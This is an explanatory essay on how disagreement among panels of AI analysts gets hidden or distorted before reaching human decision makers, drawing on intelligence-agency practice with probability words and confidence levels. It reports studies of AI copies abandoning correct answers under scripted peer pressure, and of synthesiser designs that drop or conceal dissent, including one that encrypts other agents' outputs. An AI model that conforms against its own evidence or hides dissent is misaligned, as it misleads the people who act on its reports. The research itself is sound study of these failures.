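# Presenting disagreement among AI analysts to human decision makers

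## What is false consensus among AI analysts?

Decision makers now often put one question to several artificial intelligence (AI) models, or to one model several times. The answers frequently conflict, and a person or a program has to turn them into a report before anyone can act on them. A report that hides the conflict can leave the reader more confident than the answers justify, while one that presents it poorly can leave the reader confused. Intelligence agencies have dealt with the same problem among human analysts for decades, and much of what they learned about probability words, confidence statements and recorded dissent also applies to AI analysts. Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments with AI advisers.

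Each AI analyst on a panel answers the same question separately. An analyst is a model, or one run of a model. A synthesiser, which may be another AI model or a simple rule such as taking the average, then combines the answers into one report. A decision maker reads the report, acts on it and is accountable for the result. The synthesiser receives every answer in full, but the decision maker often gets only what the synthesiser kept, and cannot tell from the report alone what is missing.

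Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a small panel of AI models called LLM Council (LLM stands for large language model) over a weekend in late 2025. According to VentureBeat, it sent each question to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, then had each model rank the others' answers with the names removed. A "chairman" model received the answers and rankings and wrote a single reply. When Karpathy used the panel to read book chapters, the models consistently praised the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which he found too wordy, while he preferred those of Google's Gemini. Because the chairman saw the rankings, the models' preferences, rather than the reader's, influenced the reply.

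The meaning of a split in a panel depends on the kind of panel. Models from different companies may differ because the companies trained them on different material or in different ways. Repeated runs of one model differ because the model picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can lead to different conclusions. A split between runs shows that the model's answer to the question is unstable, but all the runs draw on the same training. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) treats both repeated runs, which engineers call self-consistency, and panels of AI judges as cases of putting one question to several advisers.

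One model can also play several roles. Duke University (2026) recommends an "AI council", a prompt or workflow that asks for the views of a skeptic, a citation checker, an equity and accessibility reviewer and others before a final synthesiser reports. Duke's guidance credits the council with creating disagreement, which is literally true because the skeptic is instructed to object. Its objection shows that a case against exists, but not that any analyst would have reached it unprompted. An example in OpenAI's documentation is even less like a true panel, because its agents (models that work through a task in steps) mostly divide the work rather than answer the same question. Three agents review a change to a program, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests, under an instruction to reconcile conflicting findings. The security agent can find a vulnerability while the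 correctness agent finds nothing wrong, and both can be right.

### The supplier example

A company finds an intruder in its computer network and suspects that the intruder came in through a supplier's software. It has to decide whether to cut the supplier's connection. Four AI analysts examine the evidence and estimate the probability that the supplier's software was the way in. Their estimates are 12, 18, 82 and 88 percent. The mean is 50 percent, although none of the analysts gave an estimate near that.

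Disconnecting the supplier costs the company 1 unit whether or not the supplier is compromised. Staying connected costs 4 units if the supplier is compromised and nothing if it is sound. If the likelihood of compromise is *p*, the expected cost of staying connected is 4*p*, so disconnecting is cheaper when *p* is above 25 percent.

| Likelihood that the supplier is compromised | Expected cost of staying connected | Cost of disconnecting | Cheaper choice |
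|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.48 | 1 | Stay connected |
| 18% | 0.72 | 1 | Stay connected |
| 82% | 3.28 | 1 | Disconnect |
| 88% | 3.52 | 1 | Disconnect |
| 50% (the mean) | 2.00 | 1 | Disconnect |

Judged by the mean, disconnecting is better by a wide margin, and it may well be the right decision. But a synthesiser that reports only "50 percent" would report the same thing if all four analysts had answered 50, in which case nobody would have a lead to follow. Here, each pair has presumably found something that it treats as close to decisive, and the company could ask what it is, perhaps before it pays to disconnect anything.

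A panel can split even when it is working well. Fujie considers an ideal panel, whose members are competent and make their mistakes independently. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that adding such members makes the majority more reliable, but adding them also makes some visible dissent nearly inevitable. If nine advisers each have a 70 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time, but the panel will be unanimous only about 4 percent of the time. Fujie puts the threshold at 80 percent accuracy, below which dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority if there are enough advisers. A decision maker who treats dissent as failure would therefore reject many good panels, and a designer who wants to please that decision maker has a motive to hide the dissent.

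### How false consensus arises

False consensus is an appearance of agreement stronger than the independent judgements behind it warrant. (This differs from the "false consensus effect" in psychology, which is people's habit of overestimating how many others share their opinions.) *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines the term more narrowly, as agents working on a task coming to agree on a conclusion, reinforcing it, and being wrong. That definition suits an engineer looking back at a failure, but a decision maker doesn't yet know whether the conclusion is wrong. She can ask how much support it has, which may be much less than the panel's report suggests even if the panel is right. The narrower definition also leaves out cases in which the agents never agreed and only the report makes it seem that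 they did.

False consensus can arise when the synthesiser drops real dissent. In the supplier example, it might write that the intrusion probably came through the supplier, based on the estimates of 82 and 88 percent, and leave out those of 12 and 18 percent. Reporting only the mean also hides the disagreement. The figure in "the panel's estimate is 50 percent" is correct, but most readers would take it for a view that the panel shares. This can happen without any intention to mislead, because blending tends to remove whatever only one analyst contributed. In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) report that when they blended several models' answers, only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model survived.

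Dissent can also disappear before the synthesiser starts, because the analysts read one another's answers and change their own to match. Suppose the two low analysts in the supplier example see the other two's confident notes and move to 75 and 80 percent without learning anything new about the intrusion. The synthesiser then accurately reports four high figures, and the company sees unanimous agreement without learning that two of the analysts originally gave low figures. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one early, confident and incorrect message spreads through a group and produces many dependent votes.

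*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily models give way to peer pressure. The researchers wrote 480 cases of the kind that a compliance or safety office handles, each with three possible actions: proceed, block, or send for review. Four copies of a model first decided each case alone. They were then shown ambiguous comments, supposedly from colleagues, that hinted at a wrong choice without stating any vote. All nine models tested did worse. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 78 to 61 percent correct, and Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 77 to 29 percent. In 47 percent of Qwen's cases, at least three of the four copies were right alone, but at most one was still right after reading the comments. When the researchers revealed what the other copies had decided in private, six of the nine models recovered more than 90 percent of the correct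 answers they had lost. Because the researchers scripted the comments to hint at a wrong answer, these figures don't measure how often panels mislead themselves in ordinary use.

Finally, analysts can agree because they share the same errors. Suppose that all four, working separately, answer about 85 percent, but all four have misread the same log. They mistook a local time for universal time and so placed the supplier's last update just before the break-in. No analyst gave way and the synthesiser left nothing out, but all four answers rest on the same mistake. This overlap can be large. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges supplied only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones would have.

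These routes call for different remedies. Preserving the original answers lets a reader catch a synthesiser that drops dissent, but it doesn't help when analysts gave way before they answered. For that, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the agents' first answers from one another. They also recommend mixing models and prompts, which should make shared errors rarer. Rereading the answers won't reveal an error that all of them contain, so someone has to go back to the log to find it.

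### False balance

The opposite fault is false balance, which presents a weakly supported view as the equal of a well supported one. The phrase comes from criticism of journalists who give a fringe claim the same space as an established finding to seem fair.

In a variation of the supplier example, three analysts have matched the intruder's file to the supplier's latest update, and they answer between 85 and 90 percent. A fourth never received the update and answers 15 percent because the supplier has a good record. A synthesiser might write that the analysts are divided over the supplier's role and give each side a paragraph. Every sentence in that report could be true, but the report would still mislead, because the fourth analyst is relying only on a general impression and would very likely have abandoned it after seeing the file.

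Counting the analysts on each side would have helped in this example. It would mislead if one analyst had the file and three were relying on the supplier's reputation, because the lone analyst would then have the better case. Azhar and Warren describe an Anthropic experiment with this arrangement, in which four agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence they all held pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them held the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of runs, whereas a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Anthropic's own Mythos 5 was the exception, at about 85 percent. A synthesiser that assumed the larger side was better supported would have gone wrong along with the groups.

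An even-handed report on the original four answers, two low and two high, could be fair or falsely balanced, depending on what each analyst had read and how it reasoned from that to its percentage. A synthesiser that receives only the percentages cannot tell which it is.

### Commercial model councils

Several companies now sell panels of this sort. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, launched a feature called Model Council on 5 February 2026. CIOL describes it as a research mode in which several models respond to the same query at once. Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust* reports that the feature was available at launch only on the web and only to subscribers on the Max plan, and that users could open each model's full response. The same article gives the reasoning behind the product: "When multiple AI models agree, trust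 increases." Agreement probably does increase users' trust, but that trust is justified only to the extent that the models don't share their errors.

Microsoft announced its own Model Council on 30 March 2026 as part of Researcher, the Copilot agent that writes long research reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes how it works. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model work on the question at the same time, and each produces a complete report. A dedicated judge model then evaluates both reports and writes a cover letter on where they agree, where they diverge (in magnitude, framing or interpretation) and what each contributes that the other lacks. According to Microsoft's help page, the reader keeps both original reports, and the feature is part of an early-access programme called Frontier.

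Both products let the reader see the individual answers, and both point out disagreement between the models. With Microsoft's, someone who never opens the full reports should still learn from the cover letter that they conflict. The design deals fairly well with dropped dissent, since anyone can check the cover letter against the reports, and with analysts giving way, since each model writes a standalone report. It protects less against shared errors. Using models from two companies may help, but two is a small panel. If the company in the supplier example had consulted only two of its four analysts, picked at random, it would have had a one in three chance of drawing a pair within six points of each other, with no hint that the full panel was evenly split. Presenting two full reports side by side also encourages the reader to give them equal weight, even if one is better.

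Most users of Researcher won't encounter Model Council. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* lists a mode called Critique as the default where an organisation has enabled Anthropic's models. In Critique, a GPT model drafts a report, Claude reviews and strengthens it, and the user receives only the improved version. In the launch post, gauravanand reports that Researcher with Critique beat the single-model version on all four measures of a benchmark of 100 research tasks, including by 2.58 points on factual accuracy, but gives no comparable figure for Council. Critique may improve the reports, but Claude never answers the question from scratch, so the user has no second opinion to compare.

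xAI's *Multi Agent*, a documentation page that xAI last updated on 24 November 2026, describes an arrangement at the opposite extreme from Microsoft's council. A user of this system, which is still in beta, can set 4 or 16 agents to discuss a query, and a designated leader agent writes the answer. The user can read only the leader's tool calls and final response. Everything the other agents wrote is encrypted, and the system returns it, still encrypted, only if the user asks for it so that later turns of the conversation can draw on it. xAI says it does this to keep the response "clean and focused". If the four analysts in the supplier example worked this way, the company would read the leader's conclusion but wouldn't learn that two of the four had put the likelihood below 20 percent unless the leader mentioned it.

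## What do probability words hide when AI analysts disagree?

A decision maker who sees every analyst's answer can still miss a disagreement if the analysts express probabilities in words. Two analysts who both write "likely" seem to agree, though one may mean 55 percent and the other 80. American intelligence agencies ran into this problem in 1951. The lists of probability words they eventually adopted are an obvious thing to borrow for an AI panel.

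### Kent's odds table

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board of National Estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.

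This was a false consensus, although nobody had suppressed a dissent. The members had agreed on a phrase vague enough to cover opinions 60 percentage points apart, so none of them noticed the gap. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had spent five months approving judgements "with no real agreement at all".

He and a fellow member, the lawyer Max Foster, first tried to assign fixed odds to each of 11 expressions, but soon gave that up. The evidence behind most estimates was too rough to support 11 levels of likelihood, and readers wouldn't have noticed the difference between neighbouring words. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept only five levels.

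| Kent's term | Likelihood | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent kept "possible" off this scale. He wanted writers to use it only when something was neither certain nor impossible and they could not estimate its odds. He also didn't want them to qualify it with adjectives, as in "serious possibility."

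The table fits the four estimates in the supplier example poorly. The estimates of 82 and 88 percent are close, but one becomes "probable" and the other "almost certain". The 12 percent estimate becomes "almost certainly not", and the 18 percent estimate falls into a gap between two ranges. Kent's "give or take about" suggests that he didn't intend exact boundaries, but a writer still has to pick one word for each estimate.

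Kent disparagingly called the colleagues who resisted him "poets". One of them replied that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. The poets also wanted to keep phrases like "may well" for when the evidence could not support "probably" but the writer still wanted to hint at odds. Kent thought this was fudging, but he had no good answer to their point that many readers were poets too and would not notice how carefully a term had been chosen. He wrote, "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it." He dropped his plan to print the table in the back of every estimate and pestered his colleagues instead.

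Even people who liked fixed terms had trouble agreeing on what they meant. Photo-interpreters had drawn up careful definitions in which "possible" meant roughly what Kent meant by "probable", and "probable" meant roughly what he meant by "almost certain". A panel of AI models from different companies could have the same problem if each model used its words consistently but differently from the others.

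### What analysts and their readers took the words to mean

David Wark, who had consulted Kent, measured the confusion with a questionnaire for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He sent it to the intelligence agencies and to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and got answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. In the analysts' version, respondents gave the chances out of 100 that each of 41 expressions conveyed, in steps of 10, or replied that no number applied. Wark counted an expression as having a settled meaning if at least 70 percent of respondents answered within 10 points of the most common answer.

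Sixteen of the 41 terms passed. "Probably" did well. The analysts' most common answer was 75, and 90 percent of them were within 10 points of it. "Serious possibility" failed. Only 49 percent of analysts came within 10 points of the most common answer, 60, and most answers ranged from 25 to 95. "Possibly", "might", "could" and "we believe" also failed, which is a problem because cautious writers use them constantly.

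Wark also found that policy officers consistently gave lower figures than analysts. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90 among analysts and 80 among policy officers. So even when the members of each group agreed among themselves on what a phrase meant, policy officers read it as less certain than analysts intended. The survey was informal, and Wark admitted that supervisors' attitudes or collusion within an office could have influenced the answers, though he found no obvious sign of either.

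Readers can also overestimate the probability a phrase was meant to convey. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe how the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan for the failed 1961 landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent, but their written report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance". The report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable.

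### The seven bands of ICD 203

After the intelligence failure before the 2003 Iraq war, intelligence agencies wrote policies on how their analysts should express probability. Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, note that nearly all of these agencies chose standard sets of words. The American set is in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive requires analysts to take their terms from one of two parallel lists, each with seven probability bands.

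| Range | First list | Second list | Average human reading of the first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote | not given |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable | 8% |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable | 16% |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 50% |
| 55–80% | likely | probable | 69% |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable | 85% |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain | 86% |

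The figures in the last column come from Mosteller and Youtz (1990), who pooled 20 studies of how people read such words, and are not part of the directive. They are the figures that Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser used in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017).

Bands like these would have prevented the confusion of 1951, because analysts at 20 and 80 percent could not have used the same word without breaking the rules. When analysts disagree by less than that, the bands can either hide the disagreement or exaggerate it. Suppose two AI analysts put the likelihood that the supplier is compromised at 57 and 79 percent. Both write "likely", and the report doesn't show the 22-point gap. If they instead answer 79 and 81 percent, one writes "likely" and the other "very likely", and the reader sees a difference of opinion where there is practically none. A reader who took each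 word as the midpoint of its band would put the first pair at 67.5 percent each and the second at 67.5 and 87.5, turning a 2-point gap into a 20-point one.

Using both lists at once adds another false difference. If one analyst writes "likely" and another writes "probable", a reader may think they disagree, though both terms refer to the same probability band. ODNI strongly discourages mixing the lists and requires a disclaimer from anyone who does. A synthesiser that copied both analysts' wording would mix the lists without adding the disclaimer.

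A band's width matters most when the band contains the probability at which the decision changes. In the supplier example, disconnecting is cheaper above 25 percent, which lies inside "unlikely". Analysts at 21 and 44 percent would both say "unlikely", although their figures support opposite decisions. Kent made a similar point in a footnote, warning that a 30 percent chance is "highly significant" if the matter is important, but that a writer who calls it "improbable" will sound far more dismissive than he means to.

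The human readings in the table make this worse, because people take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent, which is below the directive's whole band for the word. If an analyst followed the directive and used "unlikely" to mean 40 percent, a company that read it as 16 percent would stay connected. People also misread "almost certain". Their average reading is 86 percent, which falls in the directive's band for "very likely".

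There is also no single official list. NATO's 2016 standard has five bands, and its "likely" covers 60 to 90 percent, so an 85 percent estimate is "likely" under NATO's standard and "very likely" under the American one. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) point out that the official lists vary a good deal and that few have been tested. They favour building lists from evidence about how people use the words.

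Giving readers the list doesn't seem to be enough. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, observe that people often ignore such guidelines. They tried four ways of presenting the ICD 203 ranges to 924 participants, to see whether any would bring readers' interpretations closer to the intended meanings. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought the original measure of agreement was too harsh and reanalysed the data with a fairer one. They still supported the original conclusion that the agencies' current methods do a poor job of getting writers and readers to mean the same thing.

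### How language models read the words

On an AI panel, a language model writes "unlikely", and the synthesiser that reads it may be a language model too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) compared models' readings of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz. The study asked 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each expression. Each model answered ten times with a bare number and ten times with a short explanation.

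The models did fairly well, ranking the words in the same order as people do, and nearly all of them placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" correctly. "Possible" varied most, both within and between models. The models' average for it was about 51, compared with about 37 for people, whose readings tend to cluster near zero or near 50. When several of the larger models had to explain their answers, their estimates for this word spread out further. Kent's advice against using "possible" to express odds seems sound for models too.

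Apart from the three fixed points, the models mostly assign the words higher probabilities than people do. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' averages add up to about 96. This upward shift may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence is thin. The extra shift averaged about 2 points and was only marginally significant when the models gave just numbers, and it was not significant when they also gave explanations.

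An AI analyst's "unlikely" therefore probably stands for a higher likelihood than the word suggests to a human reader. If the model is reporting a danger, as in the supplier example, this would falsely reassure the reader. A difference of a few percentage points hardly matters for most decisions, but it could matter when the decision depends on whether the probability is above 25 percent.

Asking for explanations made most models more consistent across repeated runs but increased the differences between models. Testing a single model ten times might show that it uses probability words consistently, but not whether the other models on the panel use them in the same way.

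Petridis and colleagues also gave models a number, had them choose a word for it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5's were off by 15. Four of the smallest models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than the 25-point error they would have had by answering 50 every time. A panel that includes cheap models to save money could therefore lose much of the information in those models' estimates by having them answer in words.

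These are readings of isolated words under one fixed set of instructions, and a model writing a full report may use the words differently. The reading also seems to depend on what the rest of the sentence says. Petridis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Belem and others, in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement the model took to be true. People did this too, but much less. If a synthesiser does the same, it will read "likely" as stronger from an analyst it agrees with than from one it doesn't, and will understate the dissenter's estimate even if it includes it.

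### Numbers and the case for words

The simplest remedy is to have each analyst state a percentage. Intelligence agencies have mostly refused to do this. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its staff in 2015 that it "does not condone" percentages for likelihood in its products. The usual objection is that percentages suggest more precision than the analyst has. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction, and answers that the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way.

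This is partly a claim about whether small differences carry information, which Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made in a tournament on world events, rounded them to the midpoints of various bands, and measured how much accuracy this lost. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't.

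Rounding to the seven ICD 203 bands made the average score only 0.7 percent worse, and defenders of words could fairly take some comfort from so small a loss. Using three levels, such as "low", "moderate" and "high", made it 11.8 percent worse, and using two made it 31.4 percent worse. The best forecasters lost more at every step, including an average of 6.1 percent with the seven bands. Lowenthal's extra conviction was evidently informative, at least when it came from good forecasters.

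The 0.7 percent figure understates what is lost by using words instead of numbers, for two reasons. The calculation assumes a reader who knows the bands and takes each word at its midpoint, and few readers do. It also scores forecasts one group at a time, but the user of a panel wants to know how far apart the analysts are. Rounding 57 and 79 percent to the same figure may barely change the average accuracy of the two forecasts, but it removes the disagreement between them.

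The other worry about precision is that a percentage may look scientific and so embolden a decision maker to act on a guess. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser looked for this effect among 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and a larger group recruited online. Participants read about a possible military operation, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances given either in words or in percentages. They then rated how strongly they supported going ahead on a seven-point scale.

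Numbers did not have the feared effect of making people bolder, and may make them somewhat more careful. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The online participants were also more cautious with numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who judged three operations each, the overall difference in support was too small to distinguish from chance. Whether more caution is good depends on the case, since waiting can also be a mistake. The researchers could not tell whether the caution came from thinking harder about risk or from a dislike of deciding by numbers.

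Their second experiment offers stronger support for using words. Officials estimated the chances for 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven standard words. Those using percentages scored 14 percent worse. Their estimates were more extreme, averaging 26 points from the middle of the scale, against 19 for those using words. A person who feels fairly sure may start at 100 percent and come down only to 95, whereas "very likely" covers anything from 80 percent up. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the difference, and it disappeared among the better half of the participants.

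We don't yet know whether AI analysts share this weakness. A designer can find out by scoring a model's percentages on questions with known answers. Scoring words is much harder, because someone must first decide what "likely" means. An agency could run the same check on its human staff, and Friedman and colleagues cite evidence that an hour of training reduces overconfidence considerably.

People commonly prefer words to numbers, as Wintle and colleagues acknowledge, but that preference doesn't show that they understand the words. A report can supply both, as in "likely (70 percent)", and Friedman and colleagues recommend this kind of supplement. An analyst that cannot defend an exact figure can give a range such as "60 to 80 percent", which is about as vague as "likely" but much harder to misread. A separate statement of confidence should explain how sound the basis for the estimate is.

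### When two "likely" forecasts become "very likely"

All the experiments so far gave people one source at a time. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies, with 7,334 participants, of how people combine several forecasts. It found that people tend to average numerical forecasts but are more inclined to add up verbal ones. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) describes one of the tasks, in which two advisers forecast whether a stock would rise. When both put the chance at 60 to 69 percent, most participants concluded that it was 60 to 69 percent. When both called a rise "rather likely", many participants decided that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Similarly, two forecasts of "rather unlikely" became "quite unlikely".

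It is unclear why this happens. Chicago Booth's account of the research, *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, reports that the researchers tested several explanations and found no strong support for any of them. It seems unlikely that participants thought the second verbal forecast contained more new information than a second number would. Teigen and colleagues explain the shift by whether the phrase points towards the event or away from it. They found that the direction of the shift did not depend on whether the stated probability was high or low.

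It is sometimes reasonable to reach a more extreme conclusion than either adviser did. If two advisers each reached "likely" from separate evidence, "very likely" may be justified, but not if they both read the same file. Switching from numbers to words shouldn't affect whether their evidence is separate, yet it changes what people conclude. Strueder and Windschitl, who followed up this work, note that earlier studies often found people insensitive to how independent their advisers were, though most of those studies used numbers.

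An AI panel can easily cause this error. Someone who runs one model five times and gets "likely" each time may conclude "very likely", even though all five forecasts came from one source. *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?*, a summary by the American Council on Science and Health, mentions further data in which the effect grew with the number of advisers up to about five. Five answers of "65 percent" would be less likely to push the reader's estimate up. The synthesiser can also introduce the error by turning five "likely" answers into "very likely" before anyone reads them, and a reader would notice only if the report kept each analyst's original percentage.

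## What should a statement of confidence say?

Confidence describes how sound the basis for an estimate is. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and an analyst who has never studied a two-candidate election might also give each candidate 50 percent. The first estimate rests on thorough knowledge of coins and the second on almost nothing. After an afternoon studying the polls, the analyst might change the election estimate to 80 percent, but no amount of study would change the estimate for the coin.

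The difference may not matter to someone who has to act immediately, and Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that classical decision theory treats both 50s alike. But it matters a great deal to someone who could investigate first. Suppose the company in the supplier example has an estimate of 50 percent, so that disconnecting, at a cost of 1 unit, is the cheaper choice. If a quick check could settle whether the supplier was compromised, the company would have to disconnect only half the time, and its expected cost would fall to 0.5. The check is therefore worth up to half a unit. If no check could change the estimate, as with the coin, a check would be worth nothing.

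### "High", "moderate" and "low"

American intelligence agencies usually state confidence as high, moderate or low. A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), traces how they came to do this and argues that it has worked badly.

In the 1950s the agencies applied confidence mainly to estimated quantities, such as Soviet production figures, where it resembled a margin of error. Kent didn't discuss confidence in his 1964 essay on probability words. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried separate ratings, with percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but soon stopped. An interagency committee conflated likelihood and confidence again in 1984, when its "Confidence Level Table" matched expressions of likelihood to numerical ranges.

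In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and in some areas expanding them. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant either that the judgement was about 90 percent likely to be true, or that the analysts put the likelihood nearer 60 percent and mostly agreed that the judgement was probably right. The estimate didn't explain the term, and there was little discussion of it before the war.

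After the estimate proved wrong, Congress required agencies to express uncertainty or confidence properly, and in 2007 the first version of ICD 203 directed analysts to state a confidence level and explain its basis. It didn't define the levels, so each agency wrote its own criteria. Every agency gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving the agency. Two agencies with the same evidence could therefore report different levels, such as "high" and "moderate", and a reader might mistake the difference for a disagreement about the facts.

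Senior readers complained that the statements confused them. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that distinguished the likelihood of an event from the analyst's conviction in the judgement, which he tied mainly to trust in the sources. He required separate statements of the two in the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council's products. The 2015 version of ICD 203 made this a general rule, and ODNI still forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But the directive lets analysts base confidence on logic, evidence or their understanding of the topic, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default confidence level.

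Part of the trouble is that likelihood and confidence often depend on the same facts. According to the university's paper, an analyst could plausibly write that the invented country of Sylvania will "probably" invade its invented neighbor Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence, but it would be nonsensical to write that it "almost certainly" will, with low confidence. That seems right for an invasion, because invasions are rare and only strong evidence could make one nearly certain. But it isn't a general rule. An analyst who knew only how rarely countries invade each other could be almost certain that Sylvania would *not* invade tomorrow. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a similar example of a doctor who tells a patient that she very probably doesn't have a rare disease, simply because few people have it.

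The paper offers four options for reform:

- **Reinforce:** keep the three levels and give every agency the same definitions, after a trial that is allowed to fail.
- **Refine:** rebuild the concept, which may have lost its rigour when agencies borrowed it from statistics for qualitative work.
- **Replace:** find another way to express uncertainty.
- **Do nothing.**

The paper leaves the choice to its readers, but expresses doubt that the concept is sound enough for reinforcement to work. The designer of an AI panel could easily reinforce the levels by putting the same definitions in every analyst's prompt. That would fix the inconsistency between agencies, but it wouldn't help if "confidence" covers several things that don't belong on one scale.

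### Three components of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that confidence covers at least three things. The first is the *reliability of available evidence*, meaning how far an estimate rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst already believed. In principle, one could measure this by comparing the analyst's judgement with the one she would have reached from the same evidence if she had started with no opinion. The number of sources is only a rough guide, since a single decisive source can be enough.

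The second is the *range of reasonable opinion*, or how much the likelihood could vary among plausible views of the same question. This range can be wide even when the evidence is reliable. Climate scientists run rigorous simulations, but different models and data sets can give substantially different results. The range can also be narrow when there is little evidence, as when someone with a very strong prior belief sees only one reasonable answer.

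The third component, *responsiveness to new information*, is how much an analyst expects further work to change the estimate, given the time and money available. An analyst asked for the probability of a war between the United States and China by 2030 has to speculate, and others could reasonably disagree, but another month of study probably wouldn't change the answer much. Confidence in such an estimate is low on the first two components and high on the third.

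The range of reasonable opinion, reliability and responsiveness all concern what decision theorists call second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about what the probability estimate should be. An analyst who answers 50 percent might think that the evidence supports anything from 45 to 55 percent, or anything from 10 to 90. The width of that interval is the range of reasonable opinion. Reliability concerns how much the interval depends on the analyst's starting beliefs, and responsiveness concerns how far the estimate is likely to move later.

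A decision from 2007 shows why it helps to keep them separate. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. By his own account, Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but the agency could find no reprocessing facility and no work on a weapon. He therefore told Bush that he could offer the judgement only "with low confidence". His statement made sense, although it is close to the combination that the university's paper calls nonsensical. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, that low confidence made a strike hard to justify, and that the United States would not attack.

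The low confidence came from the evidence for the rest of the programme. The analysts agreed about what the reactor was for. They could expect to learn more, and there was little harm in waiting because the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this was part of the reason Bush held back. Had there been nothing more to learn, Hayden might still have reported "low confidence", but the case for waiting would have been much weaker. President Obama faced a similar situation in 2011, when his advisers gave widely varying estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound and the agencies had run out of ways to improve them. The United States didn't have to decide again about Syria, because Israel destroyed the reactor later in 2007.

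### How officials react when analysts disagree

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether the components matter to people who make such decisions. They recruited 223 national security officials at the National War College, mostly mid-career military officers. Each official read three scenarios, about a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and a restriction on air travel in response to a reported plot. Each scenario gave the likelihood of a key fact, such as a 60 or 75 percent chance that the hostages were in the compound. It then described the analysts' evidence as little or plentiful, their disagreement as minimal or significant, and their estimate as likely or unlikely to change with more work. The researchers varied all four factors at random.

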